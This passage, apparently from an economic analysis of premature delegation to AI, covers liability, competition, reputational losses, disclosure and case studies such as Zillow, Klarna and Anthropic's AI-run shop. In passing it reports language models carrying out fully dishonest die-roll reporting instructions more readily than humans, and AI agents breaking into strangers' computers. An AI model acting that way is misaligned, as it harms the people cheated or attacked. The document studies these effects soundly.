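The problem grows with the size of the possible harm. If a failure did $4 billion of damage, the firm worth $100 million would still expect to pay only $5 million a year. A safeguard that cut that damage to $400 million would save other people $180 million a year on average and would save the firm nothing. The firm has somewhat more reason to make failures rarer than to make them less harmful. Reducing the probability of failure from 5% to 4% when the harm is $400 million is worth $1 million a year to the firm and $4 million to society.

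Competition may worsen the problem by favoring firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. A rival worth $1 billion would have to cover the full $400 million, so it expects delegation to cost $20 million a year. The small firm expects to pay $5 million a year for the same risk and can use the difference to charge less. A large company might also put the risky system in a subsidiary with few assets, if courts treat the two as separate.

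Owners of a small firm also have a reason to keep it small. If the firm kept its $10 million gain each year, it would be worth $200 million after ten years without a failure, and delegation would no longer pay. Owners who take the gains out as dividends can keep delegating profitably. Managers may be more cautious than the owners because they would lose their jobs if the firm failed.

### Business taken from rivals

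Even a firm that pays for all the harm may delegate decisions to AI too early if part of its gain is business taken from rivals.

Suppose delegation saves the firm $10 million a year in costs and brings it $15 million of profit that its rivals would otherwise have made. The firm gains $25 million, which is more than the $20 million of expected harm, so it delegates and expects to end up $5 million better off. Its rivals lose $15 million, so society loses $10 million overall.

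If the probability of failure falls as the technology improves, the firm will start delegating once that probability drops below 6.25%, although it would be best for society to wait until it drops below 2.5%. If the probability halves every year, the firm starts about 16 months too soon, even though it pays for all the damage its system does.

The rival has the same choice. If both firms delegate, neither takes business from the other, and each is left with a $10 million saving and $20 million of expected harm. The table shows the firm's expected result for the year, compared with its result if neither firm delegates.

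| | Rival waits | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | $0 | −$15 million |
| **Firm delegates** | +$5 million | −$10 million |

Each firm does better by delegating, whether or not its rival does, so both delegate and lose $10 million a year. Both may understand this, but a firm that stopped alone would lose $15 million instead. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes a similar situation, except that the firms' shared loss comes from weaker demand.

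The example assumes that customers gain nothing from the switch. If the firm wins them with lower prices or faster service, they benefit too, and society's gain is more than $10 million. Rivals' losses are a normal part of competition, and compensating them would make little sense, so making firms pay for the harm their systems do can't remove this reason for delegating too early.

### A model in which competition helps

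Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competition can also push firms toward safety. Tsoy models a company that provides a language model to several firms, which use it in their businesses and compete for customers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbot might offer unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about canceling a booking.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add and chooses how much to sell. The firms lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen, but the provider bears no direct loss. Accidents increase with sales and decrease with safety training.

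Extra safety training lowers a firm's cost per sale, which lets it sell more, partly by taking business from rivals. The business it takes adds to its own profit but not to the industry's total, so each firm invests more in safety than would maximize that total. In the two-firm example above, the chance to take a rival's business encouraged early delegation, but here it encourages safety because accidents are expensive for the firm that causes them.

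A firm that reduces its accident costs can gain much more than its industry does. The firm's gain is (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times the industry's, where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar customers find their products. When γ is 0.5, the firm gains 1.3 times as much as the industry if there are two firms and 4 times as much if there are ten.

However, the investment that maximizes industry profit is a low standard for safety, since it ignores customers altogether. Tsoy also calculates a level that takes into account what customers gain from cheaper and more plentiful products. Firms invest more than this only if

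γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2.

This never happens with two firms, but with ten it happens when γ is above about 0.42. In less competitive markets, firms invest too little even if we ignore the harm that accidents do to customers.

An appendix adds that harm, and the hopeful result then depends heavily on who pays. If enough safety training could prevent all the uncompensated harm, then with ten firms and γ at 0.5, competition leads firms to invest enough only if they pay for at least 93% of the avoidable cost of accidents. If they pay for half or less, no number of competitors is enough. These thresholds follow from the appendix's formula, but the paper does not work them out. They would be the same for harm to strangers if that harm also grew in line with sales.

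More competitors can even reduce safety spending. Each firm sells less, so it gains less from lowering its cost per sale. Suppose the accident rate is inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, and γ is 0.5. Going from two firms to ten then cuts each firm's target level of training by a third. The provider may make up for this, because one improvement to its model helps all ten firms.

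But the provider has its own reason to invest too little. It benefits from a safer model only through the fees it charges, and it shares the extra value with the firms it bargains with. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider gets half of the value, and its training helps the firms in proportion to the square root of the amount of training. If the firms still add some training of their own, the provider chooses only a quarter of the best level. The firms would be willing to pay for more as a group, but each negotiates its fee separately.

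Making the provider legally responsible wouldn't necessarily solve this. Tsoy finds that if the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, investment stays the same and fees go up to cover the provider's new costs. Adding new liability raises investment if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the product less profitable, and investment may fall.

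Tsoy's model covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training, not catastrophic risks. It is therefore better suited to a chatbot that makes small mistakes every day than to a system that might fail disastrously once in twenty years. The model also assumes that the firms are alike and that AI doesn't let one drive the others out.

### What buyers can see

The models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tsoy's main result compares firms' safety investment with what would be most profitable for their industry, while *The Security Cost of Intelligence* compares the firm's choice with what would be best for everyone. Firms can do more for safety than would be most profitable for their industry and still do less than would be best for everyone.

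The more important difference is that Tsoy's firms always pay something after an accident, partly because their reputation suffers. But buyers' demand in the model depends on prices and on how similar the products are, not on how safe they are, and the damage to a firm's reputation is an added cost per accident. The model therefore assumes that people notice accidents and blame the right firm.

In the earlier example, a firm gains $10 million a year from delegating and expects to pay $5 million for its quarter of the harm. If buyers can compare only prices, delegating might also win it $15 million of its rivals' profit, for a net gain of $20 million. If buyers can see the risk and care about it, the firm might instead lose $15 million to a more careful rival. Delegating would then leave it $10 million worse off, so it would wait, even though it pays for only a quarter of the harm.

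Competition can therefore make up for a low internalized share, but only if buyers know enough. Suppose again that customers bear $300 million of the $400 million of harm, and that the firm would lose $150 million in profit if they found out and left. The firm's expected cost is 5% of its own $100 million loss, plus 5% of $150 million multiplied by the chance that customers find out. This cost exceeds the $10 million gain only if that chance is above two-thirds.

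Buyers will struggle to judge the risk of a rare disaster in advance, because a reckless firm's record will usually look as good as a careful firm's. Tsoy's model covers frequent small errors, which are much easier to compare.

Even well-informed customers may keep using a system that harms strangers, because switching would mean giving up a lower price or a better service.

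## Do investors, customers and delegators react less when outsiders are hurt?

When a listed company gets into trouble, the change in its share price reflects how much investors expect the trouble to cost the company, including from lost customers. Researchers can therefore compare the price changes at companies that hurt their own customers with those at companies that hurt strangers. Most of the evidence comes from mis-selling, fraud and pollution. Studies of AI failures are newer and contain less information about who the victims were.

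### Separating reputation from the fine

An event study compares a share's return after an announcement with the return it would probably have had otherwise. The researcher measures how the share usually moves with the market, often over about a year of trading, and uses this to predict its return on the days around the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return.

Suppose a company is worth £10 billion and its shares normally move in step with the market. A regulator fines it £15 million and orders it to pay customers £12 million. Over three days the market rises by 0.5% and the company's shares fall by 1.2%. The difference, −1.7%, is the abnormal return. It amounts to a loss of £170 million, of which the fine and compensation explain £27 million. Economists call the other £143 million the reputational loss and take it to reflect the worse terms that investors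 expect the company to get from customers, lenders and suppliers.

The reputational loss is what remains after subtraction, so it can include things that have little to do with reputation, such as lawsuits that investors expect later. This is a particular problem in the United States, where news of an investigation, a verdict and a fine can come out over several years.

### Forty British penalties

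*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) avoids much of this problem by using British cases. During the years it covers, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the offense and the penalty together. Investors in Britain also rarely sued, so shareholders seldom had to guess at future damages.

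The two bodies announced 341 enforcement actions between 2001 and January 2011, 83 of them involving listed companies or their subsidiaries. The researchers dropped 28 of these cases because news had come out early. They dropped another 15 because the compensation was uncertain, the company had changed owners or other news about it appeared at the same time, which left 40 cases.

In 26 of these cases, the company had wronged customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage-linked policies. In the other 14, it had wronged third parties. Deutsche Bank appears in both groups. In 2004 its subsidiary Morgan Grenfell paid £190,000 for trading ahead of a client's order, which made the order more expensive for the client. In 2006 the bank itself paid £6.4 million for trading in Scania shares while collecting bids for them, which gave other investors a false picture of demand.

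The table shows average results as a percentage of company value. The ranges in the last row are rough calculations from the paper's t-statistics, which measure the size of an average relative to its margin of error.

| | Customers or investors wronged | Third parties wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
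| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |
| Likely range of the abnormal return | −5.1% to −0.2% | −2.1% to +2.6% |

The paper's best-known finding is that reputational losses are nearly nine times as large as fines. That ratio covers all 40 cases and excludes compensation. Companies that wronged customers or investors had reputational losses of about 18 times the fine, or 7.5 times the fine and compensation together. Companies that wronged third parties had no measurable reputational loss, even though their fines were larger relative to their value.

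These averages would change the best decision for the firm in the earlier example, which gains $10 million a year from delegating and runs a 5% yearly risk of a serious failure. Suppose the firm is worth $10 billion. If a failure hurts customers and its shares fall by 2.62%, its owners lose $262 million. The expected cost is then $13.1 million a year, more than the gain, so the firm should wait. If a failure hurts only strangers and the firm pays a fine of 0.19% of its value, the expected cost is less than $1 million a year, and delegating is very profitable.

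The difference between the two groups is less certain than it looks from the averages. There are only 14 third-party cases, so the data are compatible with a 2% fall in that group. Armour and colleagues find that the difference in reputational loss shrinks from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points, but remains statistically significant, once they control for company size, payment size, industry and whether the case came after the financial crisis began in 2007. When they put back most of the cases they had dropped, for a total of 80, the average fall for companies that wronged customers or investors was only 1.32%, but there was still no fall in third-party cases.

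They also checked whether shares fell simply because companies had to give up a profitable practice. Among the companies that wronged customers or investors, those whose misconduct had clearly raised profits did not lose more than the others, which makes that explanation less likely.

A more serious objection is that the third-party offenses may have done little visible harm. Half of them were failures to report transactions properly, and it is hard to name anyone who lost money because a bank sent its regulator bad data. Investors might react more strongly if a company injured people.

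### Pollution and false accounts

Pollution is a better test in this respect because its victims can be neighbors who suffer real damage. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, and that companies with larger penalties lost more. Legal penalties therefore seem to explain nearly all of the loss, with little added by customers or other trading partners.

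The sample was much larger than the British one. According to Mirova, an asset manager, it covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They then applied the method to more recent violations and found smaller share-price falls, again with no significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly had worked on the original study, so the replication was not fully independent.

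By contrast, companies that deceive their own investors suffer large reputational losses. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies that had published false accounts. Part of the companies' fall in value only corrected an inflated share price, so the researchers subtracted that part as well as the legal penalty. The remaining reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the penalty.

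If a polluter's shares fall by exactly the amount of its fine, it pays for all its damage only if the fine covers that damage. If there is no legal penalty for the damage, or a court sets the penalty at a tenth of it, these studies give little reason to expect the market to make up the difference.

### Why customers may ignore harm to strangers

Even a customer who isn't callous may stay with a company that has hurt someone else, because the harm may not change her own risk. Suppose the company's AI service saves her $200 a year, and she thinks there is a 1% chance each year that it will cost her $10,000. Her expected loss is $100 a year, so she stays. If she then learns of a failure that hurt strangers but could not have affected her, her own risk is still 1% and she still expects to save more than she loses.

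She may care about the strangers too. But if she is one of a million customers, leaving will hardly change what the company does, and it will cost her $200 a year.

The same news could make her leave if it changed her view of her own risk. If she put the risk at 3%, her expected loss would be $300, more than she saves. Alexander and Arlen use this logic in *Does Conviction Matter?* to explain the reputational cost of corporate crime. They argue that customers, suppliers and lenders respond to what a crime reveals about their own future dealings with the company. A crime against outsiders can still worry them if it shows that the company's staff are dishonest or its controls are poor.

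In their paper, they ask whether a criminal conviction hurts a company more than a settlement that avoids one. They conclude that the form of the punishment makes no difference if the facts are the same, because customers learn the same things about the company either way. Their argument is based on incentives rather than new measurements, but it fits the British results. Armour and colleagues cite earlier work by Karpoff and Lott (1993) and Alexander (1999) for the same reasoning about third parties.

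How strongly customers react when an AI system hurts outsiders depends largely on whether they use that system themselves. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers, as some did in 2026, might also break into a customer's. But if a bank's AI system wrongly rejects loan applicants from one neighborhood, that gives people who already have loans from the bank no reason to worry about their own.

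Alexander and Arlen add that trading partners can punish a company only if they have enough market power to demand better terms. The company can also reassure them by replacing managers, improving its controls or hiring an outside monitor. These changes may correct the problem, but if customers were worried only about themselves, the company could win them back by protecting them and still leave outsiders at risk.

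### Share prices after AI failures

The few event studies of AI failures show that investors react to them. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Value fell more at small companies than at big ones, and more after recent failures than after older ones.

The researchers compared failures by industry, company size, date and type of fault, but not by whether the victims were customers or strangers. Accuracy errors had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and then fairness failures. This could mean that investors care most about faults that make the product worse for paying customers. But biased systems can hurt customers too, so the ranking is only weak evidence of that.

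*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger loss, an average abnormal return of −21.04% for American banks and financial firms that had incidents. The rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days. However, the study covers only five firms, so one disaster could account for much of the average. The firms with incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy, and some may already have been in trouble. Like the study of 120 failures, it does not compare types of victim.

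Research on cyberattacks gives reason for caution about all such results. Share prices often swing more widely on days with major news, and one attack can affect several companies at once, so their losses are not independent evidence. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint covering 2012 to 2022, corrects for both problems and finds no statistically significant abnormal returns across the market. Studies of AI failures could face the same problems.

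Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, offer the best evidence that investors worry about harmful AI before anything goes wrong. They studied the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They measured how well companies managed social risks by their ESG scores, which rate a company's environmental, social and governance record. They left out technology firms to study companies that use AI rather than develop it.

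Companies in the bottom fifth for ESG had abnormal returns of −2.9%, against about +1.0% for the top fifth. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and scores for privacy and data security were most closely linked to returns. Option prices also reflected greater fear of a sudden large fall in the shares of companies with poor social scores, but analysts did not revise their profit forecasts differently for companies with high and low scores. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for holding shares that an AI scandal might damage.

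Markets need this kind of increase in the cost of capital to correct themselves. But the losses in the model are the company's own, such as fines, legal costs and damage to its reputation. These investors therefore ignore harm that falls only on others, as does the lender who cares only about repayment.

Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought those with the worst ESG scores and bet against those with the best earned about 55% between January 2023 and December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang read this as compensation for bearing risk. A manager at one of the badly rated companies might see only that its shares had done well, and so might not notice any punishment.

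### What companies tell their investors

Investors can't price a danger they don't know about. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks companies had described in their SEC filings. These filings must cover risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so companies have to disclose a danger to the public only if it could also cost them enough money to matter to investors.

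The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found 1,901 for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. They sorted incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. In half of the cases, the company had never disclosed the type of risk that led to the incident.

| Who or what the incident harmed | Share in which the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after |
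|---|---|
| Individuals or organizations | 41% |
| Groups of people | 53% |
| Society | 78% |

Disclosure differed even more by type of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of news. In one such incident in November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed no risk of this type before or after the incident.

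Companies that disclose many risks will match more incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents. By chance alone, companies would have already disclosed the type of risk involved in 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. They had actually disclosed it for 62% and 1%. The gap also appeared within single companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so differences in frankness between companies don't fully explain it.

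Disclosure has improved a lot for most risks. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for social system harms, the share barely fell, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

These results fit the idea that companies tell investors about harm that will cost them money, but they can't prove it, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies wrote and not what the incidents cost. Their categories also differ from those used here, since a harmed individual could be a customer or a stranger. They also matched disclosures to incidents loosely, so a vague sentence about unreliable AI could count as disclosure of a specific failure.

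Company size may partly explain why some risks went undisclosed. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident, even one that injured a worker, may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company. Armour and colleagues likewise found that larger companies lost a smaller percentage of their value after a penalty.

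Many developers and users of AI have no publicly traded shares, so an incident can't lower their share price. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which was privately owned, was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

### People who delegate

Experiments can show how delegators behave when someone else bears the loss. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

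Other participants had to tell a machine how to report the rolls for them. The form of the instruction made a large difference:

- When participants wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report after rolling a two, about 75% were honest.
- When they chose examples for the machine to learn from, roughly half were honest.
- When they only set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

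Cheating probably feels less like cheating when a person can ask the machine for more profit and leave the details to it, instead of writing a rule that spells out the lie. The researchers also gave written instructions to large language models and human agents, and the models carried out the fully dishonest ones far more often than the humans did.

The extra money in the die-roll task came from the researchers' budget, so participants didn't have to watch anyone lose it. The experiment shows that many people will take money at someone else's expense when the instruction is vague and the victim is remote. They might behave better if the victim were a customer they knew.

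Delegating a decision can also protect the delegator from blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put people in groups of four. The first member could divide money equally, choose an unfair division that favored the first and second members at the expense of the other two, or let the second member decide. One of the members who stood to lose could then pay to punish the others. Most of the punishment for an unfair division fell on whoever chose it, even when the first member had delegated the choice to the second. People also delegated more often when punishment was possible, which suggests they did so partly to avoid blame.

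In that experiment, the person who took the blame also lost money. An AI system has no money to lose, so if victims blame the software instead of the firm that gave it the decision, nobody pays. But Bartling and Fischbacher studied delegation to people, and victims may be less willing to excuse someone who delegates to a machine.

Neither experiment measures premature delegation directly. The cheaters in the die-roll study wanted the dishonest result, and a more capable machine would have produced it more reliably. A firm that delegates too early usually doesn't want its system to fail and may simply have misjudged the risk, so a more reliable system would do less harm. But a manager who tells a claims system to cut costs, and avoids asking how it does so, is acting much like the participants who asked the machine for profit and let it do the lying.

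## Which high-value decisions cost mainly the delegator when they go wrong?

Some delegated decisions mainly risk the delegator's own money, as Knight Capital's did. When a firm lets software buy houses or set shop prices, its owners are the first to lose money if the decisions are bad. Replacing customer-service staff with software is a less clear case, because customers suffer before the firm does. Corporate strategy is the hardest case, because the firm bears the loss but the loss may take years to appear.

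### Buying houses at a forecast price

The American property website Zillow ran a business, Zillow Offers, that bought, renovated and resold homes, relying on forecasts of each home's sale price. On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by about $304 million.

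Zillow bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The write-down was about $31,000 per home bought. The problem was probably hidden for a while because most of the homes were still unsold. Zillow also couldn't renovate and resell homes as quickly as planned, which pushed some sales into the next quarter.

Even after deciding to stop, Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. It had presumably already agreed to buy many of them and had to honor those contracts, so it could not stop as quickly as a firm that can switch off a trading program in minutes.

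Shareholders bore most of the loss. Zillow's homes division lost $422 million before tax in the quarter, while the division that includes its advertising business earned $130 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported a loss of more than $380 million, which matches a measure that excludes interest and some other costs. Zillow still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, so unlike Knight, it didn't need a rescue.

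Zillow's employees were also harmed, because cutting a quarter of the workforce meant about 1,600 jobs if the company employed about 6,400 people, as Michigan Public reported, or about 2,000 if it employed about 8,000, as the Inquirer reported. Owners who had sold to Zillow at inflated prices gained, so part of the company's loss was a transfer, as it was at Knight. People who had bid against Zillow for the same homes may have paid more or failed to buy them.

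The correction came within months and without a regulator, but it is less clear which mistake the market corrected. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes another reason, which better forecasts might not have solved: the business would have needed too much capital for too low a return. Zillow's announcement also doesn't explain how far employees could change the offers its software suggested, so the case is better evidence that markets correct bad pricing than that they correct delegation.

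### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a smaller and more complete experiment. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's Claude model, which they named Claudius, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius set prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system, but a person had to approve purchases from suppliers. Its instructions, partly reproduced in the programmer Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

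The first phase lost money. Employees talked Claudius into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic bore the losses, while its employees got the cubes cheaply. Because the losses came from individual sales, Anthropic could quickly see what had gone wrong.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering, and new instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. But it changed the models and tools over the same period, and employees had begun to tire of demanding discounts, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

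Anthropic wanted to learn from the shop's failures and could easily afford them. A shopkeeper living on the profits might have taken the decisions back after the first phase. Claudius also had unusually helpful customers. It was ready to lock in a price for a large future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. It offered another employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and a colleague objected. Ordinary customers would have less reason to warn a shop about its mistakes, and the underpaid guard would have borne part of the cost of the second mistake.

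### Replacing customer-service staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add about $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

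Klarna could count the savings almost at once, but it took more than a year to change its policy in response to the lower quality. A bad answer costs Klarna money only if customers complain, leave or discourage others from using it. Neither announcement shows how many customers left. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to present both its savings and its change of policy favorably.

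The reversal doesn't prove that the delegation was premature either. Suppose the assistant wasted ten minutes of the customer's time in 5% of its 2.3 million monthly chats, and an hour of that time is worth $15. Customers would lose about $3.5 million a year, much less than the $40 million Klarna expected to gain. The comparison could change if some customers also lost money, or if it included the agents who lost work.

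A single bad answer can cost a customer hundreds of dollars. In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight at the normal price after a death in the family and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterward. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

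The ruling made the airline pay for this error 15 months after the booking, but only because one passenger went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If an error cost each misled passenger C$650 and only one in a hundred did the same, the airline would pay an average of C$6.50 in damages per misled passenger. Customer service errors therefore cost mainly the delegator only when customers notice them and either claim compensation or take their business elsewhere.

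### Strategy and the late verdict

Corporate strategy includes decisions about which markets to enter, which companies to buy and how to divide capital among divisions. There is little evidence that large firms have delegated such decisions entirely to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by two British regulators in which financial firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous, although 55% involved some automated decision-making. The survey is two years old and doesn't measure how much money is at stake in each use. Sisodia proposes that people should keep decisions that have serious consequences, are hard to reverse and are hard to verify independently, a description that fits most strategic decisions.

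Anthropic's shop did delegate strategy on a small scale. In the second phase, Claudius got a manager, an AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management. Even with detailed records of a very small business, Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether that management had helped.

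A large company would find this much harder. Catalini and colleagues write the cost of checking a task as

cost = w × t / S,

where w is the price of an expert's time, t is the time until the result of the task becomes known, and S is the expert's experience. With the same expert, a strategy that shows its results after five years costs 20 times as much to check as a purchase that shows them after three months. The expert doesn't spend five years studying one decision, of course. The formula counts the wait as a cost because somebody remains answerable all that time for an error that nobody has found.

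A veteran may recognize a bad acquisition long before the accounts show it. But veterans are expensive, and if an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, checking costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues also argue that people gain this experience by doing routine work early in their careers, so firms that automate it may later have fewer people able to judge the big decisions.

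Even years of results may not show whether an AI system makes worse decisions than managers would, because a company's results depend on much else. Suppose an AI system that allocates a company's $10 billion of capital earns two percentage points a year less than competent managers would, a loss of $200 million a year. Suppose also that luck typically moves the company's annual return by 15 points in either direction. The uncertainty in the average return shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so it would take about 225 years to fall to one point, which is low enough to detect a two-point shortfall by the usual statistical standard. Zillow sold thousands of homes in a quarter and could compare each sale with its forecast, but a company makes a large acquisition perhaps once in several years and can't see how it would have done without it.

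Managers can also explain an early loss as an investment. Zillow's homes division lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020 and $539 million in the same months of 2021. The company had told investors that the business would become consistently profitable only at a large scale, so the losses were consistent with its plan until it changed the plan. People chose that strategy, but managers could explain away a loss from an AI system's strategy just as easily.

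Rivals can see the savings from delegation before any losses appear. Imagine an industry of 20 firms in which one hands its capital allocation to an AI system and immediately saves on staff and consultants. If a quarter of the remaining firms copy it each year, 15 or 16 of the 20 will have delegated by the end of the fifth year. If the losses from the first firm's decisions appear only in the sixth, most of the industry will already have made the same mistake. Few firms that have not delegated will be left for comparison, so poor results may look like a bad period for the whole industry.

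Investors could react much earlier, and they sometimes do punish a strategy early, because a company's share price can fall on the day it announces a bad acquisition. But to punish premature delegation, they would need to know that an AI system had made the choice and to judge that choice better than the company did. They must wait just as long as the company for evidence, and they usually have less information.

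### When the person who delegates doesn't pay

Even a firm that bears the whole loss may delegate too early, because an employee often decides whether to use the AI. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, described earlier, a worker may start delegating at a reliability of 0.8 although the organization needs 1. The worker counts the organization's full loss from errors, but also counts the effort saved by delegating, which the organization does not.

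Delegation is therefore bad for the employer, but not always premature when the worker's gains are counted too. At a reliability of 0.9, the organization loses about 0.11 on each task while the worker saves effort worth 0.25, so together they gain about 0.14. The case for calling delegation a mistake is stronger if workers care less about errors than their employer does, or if errors also harm outsiders.

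Managers can also push AI on workers too early, because average test scores can make a system look more reliable than it is in use. The paper compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but the long, weak spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the span under a person crossing it averages 6.8 meters. Similarly, a test that gives every gap in the system's knowledge equal weight understates how often users encounter the large ones.

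In the paper's basic case, the system is half as reliable for workers as it is on the test. An organization that adopts it at a test reliability of 1 will lose on unchecked work until the test reliability reaches 2. A worker who knows the true reliability and values the saved effort at 0.25 would start using it at a test reliability of 1.6, so between 1 and 1.6 managers want staff to use a tool that staff would be right to refuse.

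*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who cares less about errors than the employer does. The worker can do the task, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the paper's main numerical example, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure is a loss of 6 to the worker and 12 to the employer. A person working alone succeeds 75% of the time.

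The table applies these values to one case the paper doesn't work out. In that case, the task takes 1 unit of the worker's effort, of which the employer feels 0.3, and the worker is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worthwhile.

| | AI succeeds 65% of the time | AI succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's payoff from doing the task | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Worker's payoff from delegating unchecked | 3.1 | 3.8 |
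| What the worker does | The task | Delegates |
| Employer's payoff | 7.2 | 6.2 |

The better system leaves the employer worse off because the worker switches to it before it is good enough for the employer. The worker switches once the AI succeeds about 68% of the time, but the employer gains only if it succeeds more than about 74% of the time. At 70%, the employer loses 1.0 and the worker gains 0.3, so in this case delegation is premature for the two of them together.

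The switch is also sudden. In the basic model, a worker who gains by delegating one task gains by delegating all of them, so a slight improvement in the AI can end careful work altogether. Huang and colleagues show that the change would be more gradual if heavy delegation carried an extra penalty.

Workers also have less reason to check an AI system's work as it gets more accurate. If accuracy rises from 65% to 95%, the same amount of checking finds a seventh as many errors. Workers may therefore stop checking just as their employer begins to trust the system with more expensive decisions.

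Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. Working alone, the clinician agreed with a panel of experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15, while taking about a third less time. The model predicts this pattern, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers don't present the example as a test of the model.

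An employer could respond by rewarding checking itself, which in the model leads more workers to check. That works only if the employer can see who checks. Catalini and colleagues mention Ethan Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI at work and hide it from their managers. Their employer may bear the losses from their errors without learning that it has delegated anything.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

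Court filings offer a rough test of what happens when the person who fails to check the AI's work also bears the consequences. AI chatbots sometimes invent court cases with plausible names and dates, and lawyers have copied them into their filings. A lawyer formally approves each filing by signing it, but one who signs without looking up the cases has let the AI choose them.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The story was widely reported, and many judges have since punished lawyers for the same thing. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one added ChatGPT's citations to motions and none of the three checked them. The judge said that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would be fewer such cases.

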